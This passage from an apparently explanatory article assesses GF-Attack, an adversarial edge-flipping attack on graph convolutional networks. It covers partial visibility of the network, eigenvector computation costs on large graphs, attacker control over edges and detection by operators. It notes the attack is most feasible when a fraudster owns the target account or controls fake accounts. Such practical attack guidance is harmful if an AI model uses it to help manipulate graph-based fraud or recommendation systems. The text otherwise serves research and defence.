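An attacker who can see only part of a network may also undercount the connections of the nodes he can see. Suppose he collects profiles from a social network and finds an account with one visible friend. If the account really has 50 friends, a GCN will give a new edge to it much less weight than he expects. GF-Attack is likely to pick accounts that seem to have few friends, so missing data could lead it to choose edges that have little effect.

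Computing eigenvectors need not prevent GF-Attack from running on large graphs, because by default it uses only 128 of them. On OGB-Arxiv, the largest graph in the benchmark with 169,343 nodes, these fill about 170 MB. The Lanczos algorithm can find a few eigenvectors at the end of the spectrum without a full decomposition, in time that Chang and colleagues give as proportional to the number of edges times the number of eigenvectors. A full decomposition would produce about 230 GB of eigenvectors. It would also take roughly 517,000 times as long as on the part of Citeseer used for GF-Attack, which has about 80 times fewer nodes, so one second would become six days. If the attack needed half of the eigenvectors, as it does on Cora, they would fill about 115 GB. The defence GCN-LFR has the same problem because it uses a fixed share of the eigenvectors, so the memory they need grows with the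 square of the number of nodes.

Other attacks are harder to scale. On OGB-Arxiv, only three of the benchmark's seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit, and the researchers note that this graph is still small by industry standards.

Control over edges is a more serious limit. A user can send a payment to a stranger or follow a public account, but a friendship usually needs the other person's consent. An author can choose which papers to cite but not who cites him, and he cannot change a paper's references after publication. GF-Attack treats all these edges alike. If the attacker targets someone else and controls only his own account, he could make just one of the 2,109 candidate flips on Citeseer. The attack is therefore most plausible when the attacker owns the target, as when a fraudster wants to improve his own score, or has enough fake accounts to control the other end of the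 edge.

Flipping a single edge barely changes the degree distribution, because it alters the degrees of only two nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues do not require their attacks to preserve this distribution. They argue that it is an arbitrary property of the whole graph with no clear connection to one node's class, and that the requirement hardly weakened attacks in earlier work. An operator may still notice repeated attacks. If GF-Attack connected the same few low-degree nodes to hundreds of targets in one graph, those nodes would become hubs. The operator could also inspect new edges individually, for example by checking whether two accounts have anything in common, which is the test that GCN-Jaccard automates.

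In all the defence and transfer experiments described here, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on research datasets, so the results do not measure the damage to a service in operation. Bahi judges that the model designs at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed, which makes it even harder to apply results from GCN and related models to real services. Operators would have to test their own models under their own rules about who may create an edge.
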